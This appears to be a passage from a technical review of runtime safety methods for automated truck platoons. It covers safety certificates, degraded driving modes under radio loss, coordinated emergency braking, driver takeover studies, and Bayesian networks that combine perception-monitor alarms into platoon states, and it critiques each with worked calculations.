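A guarantee in a ConSert is a promise about a service, for example that a transmitted speed is at most 2 km/h too high. It may depend on demands, which are guarantees that the partner must provide, and on runtime evidence, which the truck checks itself. The certificate combines these conditions with AND and OR. Schneider and Trapp describe how to write such certificates and convert them into models that machines can evaluate during operation using simple logic, while engineers still do the difficult safety analysis.

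Dynamic safety contracts are a closely related approach. In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues describe how developers define the possible forms of cooperation in advance and analyse the right reaction to each condition. The vehicles then use evidence from the road to negotiate which form of cooperation is safe.

A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is a broader safety record for a system or component. DEIS, a European research project, developed DDIs because safety arguments usually had no formal link to the analyses supporting them. The design-time version connects each claim to its hazard analysis, fault trees and other evidence in one machine-readable model. The runtime version, which goes into the truck, contains only what the truck needs to check its conditions and react to changes. In the DEIS platoon example, a ConSert performs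 most of these checks and reactions.

### A certificate for two trucks

Reich and colleagues, who worked on DEIS, applied the method to a human-driven lead truck and one automated follower. Their safety goal, which has the highest integrity level, D, is that the gap never falls below the safe distance during platooning. They looked for everything that could violate the goal, and for each quantity they either assumed a worst-case value or required the trucks to monitor it.

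| What could make the gap unsafe | Protection |
|---|---|
| Follower responds too late | Worst-case response time |
| Follower accelerates too hard before it responds | Worst-case acceleration |
| Follower brakes too weakly | Worst-case braking |
| Leader brakes too hard | Worst-case braking |
| Either truck's speed is wrong | Monitoring of both speeds |
| The real gap is shorter than intended | Worst-case error |

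Worst-case values are simple to use but require longer gaps between vehicles. Reich and colleagues mention 9.81 m/s² as a possible limit on the leader's braking. At 80 km/h, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a follower that brakes at 6 m/s², that limit raises the safe distance from 6.7 metres to 22.6. The platoon would have to keep that gap even behind a leader that can't brake nearly as hard.

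Measuring the radio delay can recover some of this distance. In one variant, Reich and colleagues split the response time into a fixed worst case for computing and a radio delay that the follower measures. Suppose computing and the brakes take 110 milliseconds. Two trucks with equal brakes at 80 km/h then need 9.1 metres if the radio delay is 300 milliseconds, but 3.6 metres if the measured delay is 50 milliseconds. The monitor that measures the delay must itself meet the hazard's integrity level, which here is D.

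The follower has the final responsibility for the gap, because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state if the link fails. The leader only has to supply its speed. The follower's certificate then has three levels:

| Follower's guarantee | Radio delay | Follower's speed signal | Leader's speed overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality platooning | under 300 ms | healthy | at most 2 km/h |
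| Medium-quality platooning | under 300 ms | healthy | at most 4 km/h |
| No safe platooning | otherwise | otherwise | otherwise |

The leader measures its speed with the wheel sensors of its stability control system and also calculates it from engine speed. While both methods work, it guarantees the 2 km/h limit. If the wheel sensors fail, it can guarantee only a 4 km/h limit, and the follower drops to the medium level.

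The follower has to lengthen the gap because an overstated speed makes the leader's stopping distance look longer than it is. If the error is $\Delta$, the missing distance is

$\dfrac{v_{ahead}^2 - (v_{ahead}-\Delta)^2}{2b_{ahead}}$

When braking at 6 m/s² from 80 km/h, a speed error of 2 km/h adds 2.0 metres to the required gap and an error of 4 km/h adds 4.0, so losing the wheel sensors lengthens the gap by about 2 metres. If the trucks had switched to adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the gap would have grown to almost 29 metres. Intermediate levels let the platoon keep most of its fuel saving after a minor fault, which is a good reason to include them.

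Reich and colleagues worked out the example on paper, without a simulation or test drive. The example shows that engineers can derive a runtime certificate from an ordinary safety analysis, but not that 300 milliseconds or 2 km/h are the right limits for a real truck.

### What the certificate does not check

None of the conditions checked on the road involves the measured gap. If the follower's camera software measures a 12-metre gap as 20 metres, the radio delay and both speeds can still be within their limits, so the certificate continues to guarantee high-quality platooning. The safety analysis considers a gap that is shorter than intended, but it assumes a worst-case measurement error. A learned component's error can exceed any such limit small enough to allow a short gap.

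Engineers could add "perception is healthy" as another condition, but they would need a monitor that can establish it at integrity level D. SafeML's statistical distance would not be enough. Reich and colleagues leave uncertain perception to future work and suggest probabilistic reasoning for it.

Even ordinary hardware can be judged healthy when it cannot do its job. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that had to land in Amsterdam in 2005 because two engines had run out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It computed the right commands but could not transmit them. The backup system did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed. A leader's certificate could fail in the same way if the health check covers the speed sensor but not the software that transmits its readings.

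Kabir and colleagues object that ConSerts and dynamic safety contracts both use conditions that are either true or false. In the truck example, a delay of 299 milliseconds permits platooning, but one of 301 milliseconds forbids it. A delay that fluctuates around the limit could make the follower open and close its gap repeatedly. The certificate also treats a condition that barely holds like one that holds by a wide margin, so it still permits platooning when several readings are marginal at once. Kabir and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, the subject of the next section, to represent such uncertainty.

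### Driving with a worse radio link

When a certificate no longer permits platooning, the follower still needs a safe way to continue driving. Most published designs deal with a failing radio. In an early example, the degraded cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) of Ploeg and colleagues, the follower stops relying on the radio for the acceleration of the vehicle ahead when the delay grows too long, and estimates it from its own sensors. This keeps some of the advantage of CACC over plain ACC. As Hasan and colleagues point out, the switching rule was designed for a delay that grows slowly, and Ploeg and colleagues left irregular message losses for later work.

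Hasan and colleagues' 2023 design addresses those losses. Each follower counts how many messages in a row it has missed from the leader and from the vehicle directly ahead, and rates each link as good, fair or poor. The ratings determine how it drives:

| Driving mode | Link to leader | Link to vehicle ahead | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full platooning | good | good | 5 m |
| Full platooning, longer gap | fair | good | 6.3 m |
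| CACC | poor | good | 15.9 m |
| CACC, longer gap | any | fair | 19.9 m |
| ACC | any | poor | 35.4 m |

Full platooning keeps a constant distance and needs data from both vehicles. CACC keeps a time gap of 0.5 seconds and needs data only from the vehicle ahead. ACC keeps a time gap of 1.2 seconds. The two intermediate modes lengthen the gap by a quarter, so a brief loss of messages does not immediately force a change of controller. When the link improves, the follower shortens the gap again.

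Each follower switches driving modes individually. This suits a platoon because the last vehicle is farthest from the leader and usually has the worst link to it. The vehicles near the front can stay close together while the last one or two drop back.

The researchers tested the design in a simulation with seven vehicles at 100 km/h. To overload the radio channel, they surrounded the platoon with 400 other vehicles, each sending 50 messages a second. The leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down by 10 km/h. When every follower stayed in full platooning mode with a 5-metre gap, the last vehicle crashed in three of five runs. The leader's messages took an average of 433 milliseconds to reach it over 100 runs.

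With switching, the platoon had no collisions while cruising under any of the 13 combinations of limits that the researchers tried. Across these combinations, a link was rated fair after one to four lost messages and poor after three to six. With low limits, the last two vehicles changed modes often and their gaps swung between about 10 and 15 metres. Higher limits gave steadier driving and kept the front of the platoon close together. A manufacturer could therefore choose limits that look good in normal driving but leave the last vehicle too close in an emergency stop.

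### Braking as a group

Hasan and colleagues also simulated emergency stops. With normal braking, each vehicle brakes fully as soon as it receives the leader's warning. A follower that receives the warning late may hit the vehicle ahead, which is already braking hard.

Synchronised braking avoids this by having every vehicle wait until an agreed moment and then brake fully. The wait gives the warning time to reach the last vehicle, but the leader keeps driving towards the hazard. In the enhanced version, the vehicles brake gently during the wait, at 2 or 3 m/s², and the last vehicle brakes fully immediately because no platoon member is behind it. Gentle braking also gives a follower that has missed the warning time to detect by radar that the vehicle ahead is slowing.

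The table combines results from two sets of tests with the leader's stopping distances. In the fixed-mode tests, the vehicles braked from one driving mode with various gaps. In the switching tests, they could change modes before the emergency. Both sets of tests used gaps shorter than the literature recommends. The stopping distances in the enhanced version are for gentle braking at 3 m/s².

| Braking method | Runs with a collision, fixed mode | Runs with a collision, switching | Stopping distance, 0.43 s wait | Stopping distance, 1.12 s wait |
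|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51 of 60 | 44 of 65 | 61 m (no wait) | 61 m (no wait) |
| Synchronised | 12 of 60 | 1 of 65 | 73 m | 92 m |
| Enhanced | 2 of 60 | 1 of 65 | 68 m | 79 m |

In this simulation, coordinated braking prevented collisions inside the platoon. Once the vehicles could switch modes, the enhanced version prevented no more collisions than the simpler one, but it stopped the leader sooner. The remaining collision involved the last vehicle, which received the warning after 1.6 seconds in one case and 2.8 seconds in the other.

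Longer gaps did not make up for poor coordination. In another test with normal braking, the researchers doubled the full platooning gap to 10 metres and the CACC time gap to 1.0 second. Seven of the 13 combinations of limits led to a collision, as many as before. The researchers attribute this to vehicles losing more radio messages when they are farther apart and ending up in ACC.

Waiting to brake lengthens the leader's stopping distance. With a stalled car 65 metres ahead, the leader would stop in time if it braked at once but would hit the car under either coordinated method, even with the shorter wait. Hasan and colleagues reply that a platoon using normal braking has to brake less hard to avoid collisions between its own vehicles, which also lengthens the leader's stopping distance. The best choice depends on how far away the hazard is.

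Waiting is also a bad response to something inside the platoon. If a motorcycle pulls into a 10-metre gap, a follower at 80 km/h can't wait for an agreed moment, because it travels 9.6 metres in 0.43 seconds.

These results come from identical vehicles on a flat road that can all brake at 8 m/s². A loaded truck may not be able to brake that hard. The simulation assumed that a mixed platoon would brake no harder than its weakest member can, which would again lengthen the leader's stopping distance.

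### When perception has failed

Switching to ACC makes sense when the radio link is lost, because the follower's own sensors still work. If those sensors or the neural networks that interpret their data are faulty, ACC can be a poor response, because the follower gives up the leader's accurate speed and acceleration and keeps the faulty measurement. Hasan and colleagues explicitly allow ACC only when no onboard sensor has failed.

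Kabir and colleagues recommend switching to ACC whenever the follower can't verify that its gap and speed are safe, either because a value is missing or because the vehicle has detected it poorly. ACC is a good fallback if the leader's speed is missing, but if the follower's camera can't reliably detect the truck ahead, the switch makes the follower more dependent on that camera.

The danger depends on the type of error. If the camera software overstates every gap by 8 metres, a follower that aims for 28.7 metres at 80 km/h will settle at 20.7 metres, which is probably still safe because the longer gap leaves room for the error. But if the software stops detecting the trailer ahead, ACC accelerates towards its set speed as if the lane were empty. From 10 metres back, a loaded truck accelerating at 0.3 m/s² would hit the trailer in about 8 seconds, even if the leader never braked.

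Many ACC systems measure distance with radar, so they remain a good fallback when only the camera network has failed. The follower's software must then determine which sensor is wrong. This requires a third source or a separate health check for each sensor.

According to Hasan and colleagues' review, Van Nunen and colleagues designed a method that takes the radar's inaccuracy as an input and selects a longer time gap when the radar degrades. This is better than a fixed switch to ACC, provided that the radar still detects the vehicle and the software can estimate how inaccurate it is. The method does not help when a network misses a vehicle altogether, because there is no measurement to correct.

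With a working radio, the follower can also open the gap without measuring it. If it drives 5 km/h slower than the speed the leader transmits, the gap grows by 18 metres in 13 seconds. But if the leader overstates its speed by 2 km/h, the gap grows by only 11 metres, and with an error of 4 km/h it grows by less than 4. Drivers or controllers behind the follower also need a warning that it is slowing down.

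This method protects the follower only from hitting the leader, so a follower without usable perception can't rely on it for long. The follower needs another sensor that can guide it to a stop, or a person who can take over.

All these responses begin only after the system has detected a failure, so a plan for widening the gap cannot help if no monitor detects that the network has missed the car ahead. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call such methods reactive and find that they dominate the handling of internal faults. The methods they reviewed for unfamiliar inputs rely heavily on tests, whereas those for physical hazards typically offer formal guarantees.

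Proactive methods prepare for several possibilities before it is clear which one is true. In Zheng and colleagues' motorway example, a car in the next lane may or may not cut in. The automated vehicle follows a path that leaves room for both outcomes and commits to one later. A follower could do the same when its sensors disagree about whether a car is entering the gap, by easing off the accelerator immediately and then either braking or closing up again.

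With contingency planning, the follower doesn't have to wait for a definite alarm, which is valuable when it has less than half a second to respond. The weakness is that the planner has to include the right possibilities. Zheng and colleagues limit contingencies to events whose general form engineers know at design time. Engineers can plan for an undetected car in the gap without predicting why the network will miss it, but a follower that always prepared for one could never follow at 10 metres.

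### The driver as a fallback

Many current platoons still have a driver in the second truck, but this driver cannot be relied on to handle every perception failure. Few people could start braking within the 0.45 seconds available at a 10-metre gap, even if they were watching the road continuously.

Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, studied this kind of takeover with 50 licensed drivers in a moving simulator. An automated follower kept a 10-metre gap at 80 km/h behind an automated leader. At a random point, the leader braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² and the platoon simultaneously disconnected, so the participant had to take over. Each participant did this with and without a display showing the connection status and the distance to the leader.

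The display made people more willing to leave the automation alone. Without it, they intervened 80% more often before the leader braked (95% confidence interval 33% to 145%). The researchers regard fewer interventions as an improvement because unnecessary ones disturb a platoon.

The display did not make the takeovers safer. Participants hit the leader in 56 of 145 trials with the display (39%) and in 32 of 148 without it (22%). The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis, which accounted for the strong effect of trial order on collisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the display caused more crashes. One plausible explanation for the higher collision rate is that people who trusted the display stayed 10 metres behind the leader, while those without it had already intervened to lengthen the gap.

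Collisions were about as common when the leader braked gently as when it braked hard. If the leader slows at 2 m/s², a follower that keeps its speed closes a 10-metre gap in 3.2 seconds. Some participants evidently didn't brake hard enough in that time, which suggests people supervising a platoon may be slow to recognise that they have to act.

Hager and colleagues found no significant difference in reaction time, but they analysed only trials in which the follower was at least 2 seconds behind the leader when it braked. At 80 km/h that is 44 metres, so the result is weak evidence about reactions at 10 metres. The participants were ordinary drivers, and professional truck drivers with training might do better. They would still face the problem found in an earlier simulator study, cited by Hager and colleagues, in which higher levels of automation made drivers sleepier and less alert.

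A driver is a more realistic fallback if the automation opens the gap first. Someone who needs 1.5 seconds to take over and brake requires a gap of about 33 metres at 80 km/h, assuming equal brakes. Starting from 10 metres and driving 5 km/h slower than the leader, the follower would take 17 seconds to open that gap. This could work when a camera is gradually getting dirty, if a monitor raises the alarm early enough, but not when a car cuts in unnoticed just before the leader brakes.

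## Bayesian networks that combine monitor signals into a platoon state

A follower's monitors supply separate signals, such as an alarm about a traffic sign, a doubtful gap measurement or a late radio message. A Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, can combine these signals into a probability for each situation the platoon might be in. Three studies, each building on the one before, apply this method to the same two-vehicle platoon. The most recent uses SafeML's alarm as an input.

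### How the network combines evidence

Each variable is a node in the graph. An arrow from a parent node to a child node means that the parent directly influences the child. Every child has a conditional probability table, which lists how likely each of the child's values is for every combination of its parents' values.

Suppose spray from the leader's wheels covers the sensors 10% of the time and can cause two problems. It can make a speed sign unreadable, and it can make the two trucks' measurements of the gap disagree. With invented numbers, the tables might be:

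| Spray | Sign unreadable | Gap measurements disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 50% |
| No | 1% | 1% |

The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry for each node:

$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$

The probability of spray and both problems is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the probability of both problems without spray is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009. If the follower observes both problems, the probability of spray is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.00009), or 99.6%. If only the sign is unreadable, the probability is 74%.

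Each problem occurs 5.9% of the time overall. If the two were independent, both would occur at once 0.35% of the time, but the correct figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees partly because fault trees assume that their basic events are independent.

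The tables grow quickly, however. A node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 rows. If the node has six possible values, somebody has to supply 160 independent numbers.

### Six states for two vehicles

In 2019, Kabir and colleagues designed a Bayesian network for a vehicle following one leader. The follower has to keep a safe distance and obey the speed limit. The network estimates which of six states the follower is in, and engineers assign an action to each state before release.

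| State | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Gap safe, speed within the limit | Continue |
| S1 | Gap safe, speed over the limit | Slow to the limit |
| S2 | Gap too short, speed within the limit | Slow until the gap is safe |
| S3 | Gap too short, speed over the limit | Slow until both are right |
| S4 | As S3, but far too close | Brake to a stop |
| S5 | Gap or speed limit cannot be verified | Switch to adaptive cruise control (ACC) |

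One group of nodes compares the follower's speed with the limit and another compares the gap with the safe distance. A detection quality node checks that the two vehicles detect each other and that their measurements of the gap roughly agree. Kabir and colleagues also require a certificate of validity for the speed limit, from other vehicles or a roadside unit, because nearby vehicles can hide signs and a limit may no longer apply a little further on.

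They first tested the network with inputs that were certain, and published one case for each state. In the first case, the follower drives at 48 mph in a 50 mph zone, the two vehicles measure the gap as 6.0 and 6.2 metres, and the network returns S0. In the last case, the certificate is missing and the network returns S5. This doesn't show that the missing certificate alone leads to S5, because the two gap measurements also differ by 0.7 metres, more than the permitted 0.5.

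A follower is in S4 only if it is over the speed limit. At 37 mph and 1.8 metres behind the leader, it must brake to a stop if the limit is 30 mph. If the limit is 50 mph, it is in S2 and only has to slow down, even though the risk of a collision is the same.

Kabir and colleagues then ran a case with uncertain inputs, including an 80% chance that the speed was within the limit. The results were 53% for S0, 13% for S1, 6% for S2, 1% for S3, 0% for S4 and 26% for S5 (99% in total because of rounding). These figures match a 74% chance that everything can be verified and a 90% chance that the gap is safe. S0 is then 0.74 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 53%, S1 is 0.74 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 13%, and S5 is the remaining 26%.

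The follower acts on the most likely state, so in this example it continues as normal despite a 26% chance that it cannot verify its gap or the speed limit. If the chances for speed and gap stayed the same, it would switch to ACC only if the chance of failed verification exceeded 42%. Kabir and colleagues call choosing the most likely state simplistic, and suggest choosing the more safety-critical state when two are about equally likely.

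The rule also brings back the weakness that Kabir and colleagues criticised in ConSerts, where a tiny change can end platooning. When two states are about equally likely, a change of one percentage point in their probabilities can switch the follower from one action to another.

### A sign classifier supplies the uncertainty

The 2019 network received its speed limit from outside. In *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021) replaced the certificate with the follower's own reading of the speed-limit sign. They trained a small neural network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (39,209 training images and 12,630 test images). The images vary in weather, light and distance, and some kinds of sign are much more common than others. The classifier classified at least 90% of the test images correctly.

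The classifier estimates its model uncertainty from repeated passes with dropout and its data uncertainty from an extra output. Gautam and colleagues add the two and convert the total $u$ into a probability that the reading is correct, using logistic regression:

$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 u)}}$

The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted to images with known correct answers, and $\beta_1$ is negative, so the probability falls as uncertainty rises. This probability goes into the node for the validity of the speed limit. The estimate is reasonable for images like those used to fit the curve, but it may be much too high for unfamiliar ones.

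They tested four levels of confidence in the sign. All other inputs were artificial and indicated that the follower was safe.

| Probability that the reading is correct | Likeliest state | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | S0 (100%) | Continue |
| 70% | S0 (70%) | Continue |
| 40% | S5 (60%) | Switch to ACC |
| 0% | S5 (100%) | Switch to ACC |

This is better than trusting every reading completely, which is the error Gautam and colleagues wanted to correct. But the Bayesian network adds almost nothing in these tests, because the probability of S0 is just the input value and the probability of S5 is the remainder. A rule that switches to ACC when confidence falls below 50% would make the same four decisions.

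The 50% threshold is also hard to justify. Gautam and colleagues point out that continuing at 70% lets the car keep moving despite some uncertainty, but the car would also keep moving in ACC, with a longer gap.

Replacing the certificate with a classifier changed what "valid" means. The certificate was supposed to confirm that the limit applies at the follower's present position. A classifier can only estimate whether it has read the sign correctly, and a correctly read 80 sign may apply to an exit lane or to a stretch of road that has ended. The benchmark also consists of images of signs, so it does not test whether a vehicle can find a sign in a road scene. If the trailer ahead hides a sign completely, the classifier produces no reading and no confidence value.

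### Adding SafeML's alarm

In 2025, Arshadizadeh and colleagues kept the two vehicles and six states but added a node for SafeML's alarm and redefined the states as levels of risk. S1 now means safe with some uncertainty, S2 a warning, S3 elevated risk and S4 high risk. S5 is a critical failure of learned perception, with a fallback such as ACC.

The benefit is clearest in one case, where the classifier reads a 30 sign as 60, an error that no speed or distance sensor could have revealed. The follower is driving at 40, so its speed appears legal, and the gap is acceptable. Without an alarm, the most likely state is therefore S0. When SafeML raises an alarm, the probability of S5 rises from 4% to 54% and the follower falls back.

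The 54% is less informative than it appears. The two results tables contain 16 cases, but only four different sets of probabilities:

| SafeML alarm | Speed compared with the limit | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | within | 42.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| No | over | 10.2% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| Yes | within | 2.4% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
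| Yes | over | 3.0% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 42.5% |

Two yes-or-no inputs determine every row, because Arshadizadeh and colleagues kept the gap and the other distance settings constant. A short rule would produce the same decisions: fall back if there is an alarm, otherwise slow down if the speed is over the limit, otherwise continue. The network might be more useful if several inputs were doubtful at once, but the experiment doesn't test that.

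The first row is strange because the network gives a 28% chance of elevated or high risk even though there is no alarm, the speed is legal, and both vehicles measure a gap of 6 metres when 5 is supposed to be safe. The last row is also hard to explain, because exceeding the limit lowers the probability of a perception failure by 12 percentage points, although the alarm means that the limit may be wrong.

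The comparison without SafeML is also flawed, because its probabilities are identical to those for SafeML with no alarm. A Bayesian network with no information about an alarm should average over both possibilities. Assuming that alarms occur on 10% of signs, whatever the speed, the probability of S5 without a monitor should be about 9% when the speed is within the limit, not 4%. The experiment therefore compares an alarm with no alarm, rather than a platoon with SafeML and one without it.

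### How often would the alarm be right?

To calculate the probability that an alarm signals a misreading, the network needs the rate at which SafeML raises alarms on signs that the classifier has read correctly. Suppose the classifier misreads 2% of signs and SafeML catches 80% of the misreadings. If it also raises an alarm on 1.4% of correct readings, 54% of its alarms will be right. If it raises an alarm on 10% of correct readings, only 14% of its alarms will be right.

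Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not report this rate. They used 80% of the benchmark for training and the rest for validation, but their ten cases with SafeML include only four correct readings. Two of these four triggered false alarms, both on an 80 sign. Four readings are far too few to estimate a rate, and the cases were not chosen at random.

The rate also depends on the alarm rule. In the paper's formula, one deviating colour channel is enough for an alarm, but in its text all three must deviate. If each channel independently falls below the threshold by chance on 1% of familiar images, the formula's rule gives false alarms on about 3% of those images and the text's rule on one in a million. Real colour channels are strongly correlated, so the difference would be smaller, but the two rules would still need different probability tables. All three channels deviated in every misread sign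 reported in detail, so these examples don't show which rule was used.

Some of the labels are wrong as well. One case without SafeML has a follower at 80 and a limit of 30, but the table lists its speed as within the limit. The two cases in which SafeML raises no alarm are supposed to show how misreadings go unnoticed, yet the classifier read both signs correctly. The paper mentions that SafeML occasionally misses errors, but its tables contain no example of a missed error.

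SafeML's result enters the network as a yes or no, so a p-value just below 0.01 has the same effect as one near zero, and one just above 0.01 has no effect. Gautam and colleagues, by contrast, preserved the difference between 70% and 99% confidence.

### The assumed safe distance and the fallback

All three studies take the safe distance as given. Kabir and colleagues set it at 5 metres for a follower at 48 mph (77 km/h). If both vehicles brake equally hard, the follower has about 0.23 seconds to respond. The simulation study described earlier assumed a delay of 110 milliseconds for a truck, which is nearly half of that time. If the response takes 0.3 seconds, the safe distance rises to 6.4 metres. The follower in the first test case, 6 metres behind the leader, would then be in S2 instead of S0.

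Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that many more factors affect the safe distance, but leave its calculation outside their paper. That omission is reasonable for a demonstration, but the later studies did not correct it. In the four sign-reading tests, Gautam and colleagues set the safe distance at 2 metres for a follower at 40 mph, which covers that distance in 0.11 seconds. They also accept a difference of up to 2 metres between the two vehicles' measurements. In the 2025 tests, the safe distance is 5 metres and the follower drives at up to 90 km/h, at which speed it covers that distance in 0.20 seconds.

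The fallback for S5 does not fit the failure in the two later studies. ACC opens the gap, but it cannot correct a speed limit the camera has misread. With the 30 sign, the follower would continue behind the leader at 40, just farther back. If the leader then left the road, ACC would accelerate to its set speed, which might be the misread limit of 60.

The follower could instead request the limit from the leader by radio or look it up on a stored map. If neither is available, it could use the lower of the last confirmed limit and the new reading. With the 30 sign, that would be safe only if the last confirmed limit was also low. A sudden drop in speed would also endanger the follower if another truck were close behind.

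S5 in the 2019 table combines two problems, a missing speed limit and a doubtful gap measurement. The follower needs another source for the limit in the first case and another way to measure the gap in the second. Rushby's principle that a diagnosis must be precise enough to select a response is a good argument for splitting S5 in two.

### Likeliest state or least expected harm

Choosing the most likely state ignores how bad each mistake would be. Suppose continuing with a wrong speed limit has a loss of 10, an unnecessary switch to ACC has a loss of 1, and the correct choice has a loss of 0. If the reading is 70% likely to be right, continuing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and switching has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The follower should continue only if the reading is at least 91% likely to be right. The 50% threshold would be correct if both mistakes were equally bad.

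With more than two states, the follower should choose the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s C(a,s)\,P(s)$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $C(a,s)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in that state. The table applies this to the 2019 probabilities with invented costs. It omits S4, which had a probability of 0%. "Slow down" means staying in the platoon but dropping back a little.

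| State | Probability | Continue | Slow down | Switch to ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, safe | 53% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S1, over the limit | 13% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| S2, gap too short | 6% | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| S3, both | 1% | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| S5, cannot verify | 26% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| **Expected cost** | | **4.7** | **1.8** | **2.4** |

Continuing is the worst of the three actions, although S0 is by far the most likely state. The assigned losses are debatable, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Even if every loss for continuing were 60% lower, slowing down would still have a slightly lower expected loss.

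The penalty assigned to each action would also have to change with the situation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) points out that whether a failure is dangerous depends on the circumstances at the time. It describes SINADRA, a framework that uses Bayesian networks to estimate risk from features of the current situation. For a follower, slowing down should carry a higher penalty when another truck is 10 metres behind, and exceeding the limit should carry a higher penalty at a construction site than on an empty motorway.

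Minimising expected harm requires much more accurate probabilities than choosing the most likely state does. When nothing is wrong, the 2025 network gives a 15% chance of elevated risk and a 13% chance of high risk. These errors don't affect the choice of the most likely state, because S0 still has the highest probability. But if continuing in a state of elevated risk has a harm of 25, as in the row for S3, that state alone adds 3.8 to the expected harm. The follower would almost never drive normally, and the platoon would lose its fuel savings.

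### The case for modelling perception failures

The best argument for this approach is that it includes failures of learned perception in the safety analysis. Arshadizadeh and colleagues note that earlier platoon networks did not explicitly model these failures. In the certificate Reich and colleagues worked out for two trucks, every condition could hold while the camera software was wrong. With a node for perception failure, engineers must at least estimate how often it happens and decide how to respond.

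Arshadizadeh and colleagues also expect the network to distinguish causes, such as a misread sign and a faulty sensor. The spray example shows how this could work, since two simultaneous problems were strong evidence of a common cause. None of the three platoon studies lists a node for spray, weather or darkness, so their networks can't make that inference. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) includes weather, lighting and dropout uncertainty in a similar network for the object detector of a self-parking car.

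Even with such nodes, the network may still misidentify causes, because a Bayesian network can represent correlations accurately even when its arrows do not represent causes. In an example by Gansch and colleagues, a camera system misses fewer objects in bright scenes, partly because the weather affects both the light and the detector. Brightening every image would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. According to a causal analysis of the same numbers, medium brightness works best, lowering the rate to 5.39%. SafeML can raise a useful alarm from a correlation alone, but choosing a remedy requires knowing what caused the misreading.

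The third argument is caution, since the follower falls back if SafeML raises an alarm, even when its speed and gap appear normal. That is sensible if the fallback suits the failure.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues plan to let the network use earlier readings as well as the current one. This could prevent the follower from switching back and forth when two states are almost equally likely, though successive images of the same sign often share the same error. They also want to adjust SafeML's sensitivity to the level of uncertainty and let the network choose a fallback that suits the context, which might solve the problem with ACC. They would then test the system with more vehicles and on real hardware. Kabir and colleagues had proposed combining the network with ConSerts and allowing for actions with uncertain effects, such as braking that is weaker than expected.

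### Where the probabilities should come from

The 2025 paper does not explain where its conditional probabilities come from, so readers cannot judge whether 54% is too high or too low. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the network's arrows and that the probabilities be estimated from data, because people's own estimates are prone to bias. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance let experts fill in the first version of the probability tables, then refine the tables with data from simulation or operation.

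Data that mix different conditions can also mislead. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large collection of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. An ordinary table entry of 23% would not show whether it came from 22 people or 2,200.

They therefore replace each entry with a distribution that becomes narrower as evidence accumulates. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, their central estimate is

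$\dfrac{r+1}{r+s+2}$

which gives 25% for people in fog at dawn or dusk. The plausible range is roughly 10% to 44%. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives an estimate of 33% instead of zero, with a very wide range. A follower that meets these conditions could keep a longer gap because so little is known about them.

The vehicle may also be unsure which conditions it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of fog, Herd and colleagues add 0.8 of each new success or failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. This works only if the estimate of the conditions is sound. When they deliberately assigned clear-weather results to fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog rose, especially where there was little real evidence.

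Herd and colleagues doubt that engineers can build and maintain one Bayesian network for a whole vehicle, and prefer a separate model for each learned component. The platoon networks are small enough to avoid this difficulty for now, but adding weather, link quality, trailer types and more followers would enlarge their probability tables. Herd and colleagues have not yet tested how to combine their separate models.

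Engineers can check the probabilities against observed outcomes, however they obtained them. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a method that used conditional relationships measured in simulation to estimate the collision risk for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. They could still all be twice too high, but the platoon studies lack even this kind of evidence. A similar test could run the two trucks past thousands of simulated signs. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the classifier should misread about 54% of the signs for which the network gave a 54% chance of perception failure.

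## Whether monitors catch the errors that matter

A monitor's alarm helps a following vehicle only if it coincides with an error that could cause a crash. Developers often test only whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. A good score on that test doesn't show whether the monitor also detects wrong outputs from the network, or which of those errors are dangerous.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

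The first two questions give four combinations:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It detects an ordinary trailer in daylight | It misses a motorcycle in good light |
| Unfamiliar input | It detects a trailer in a colour absent from the training data | It misses an overturned truck |

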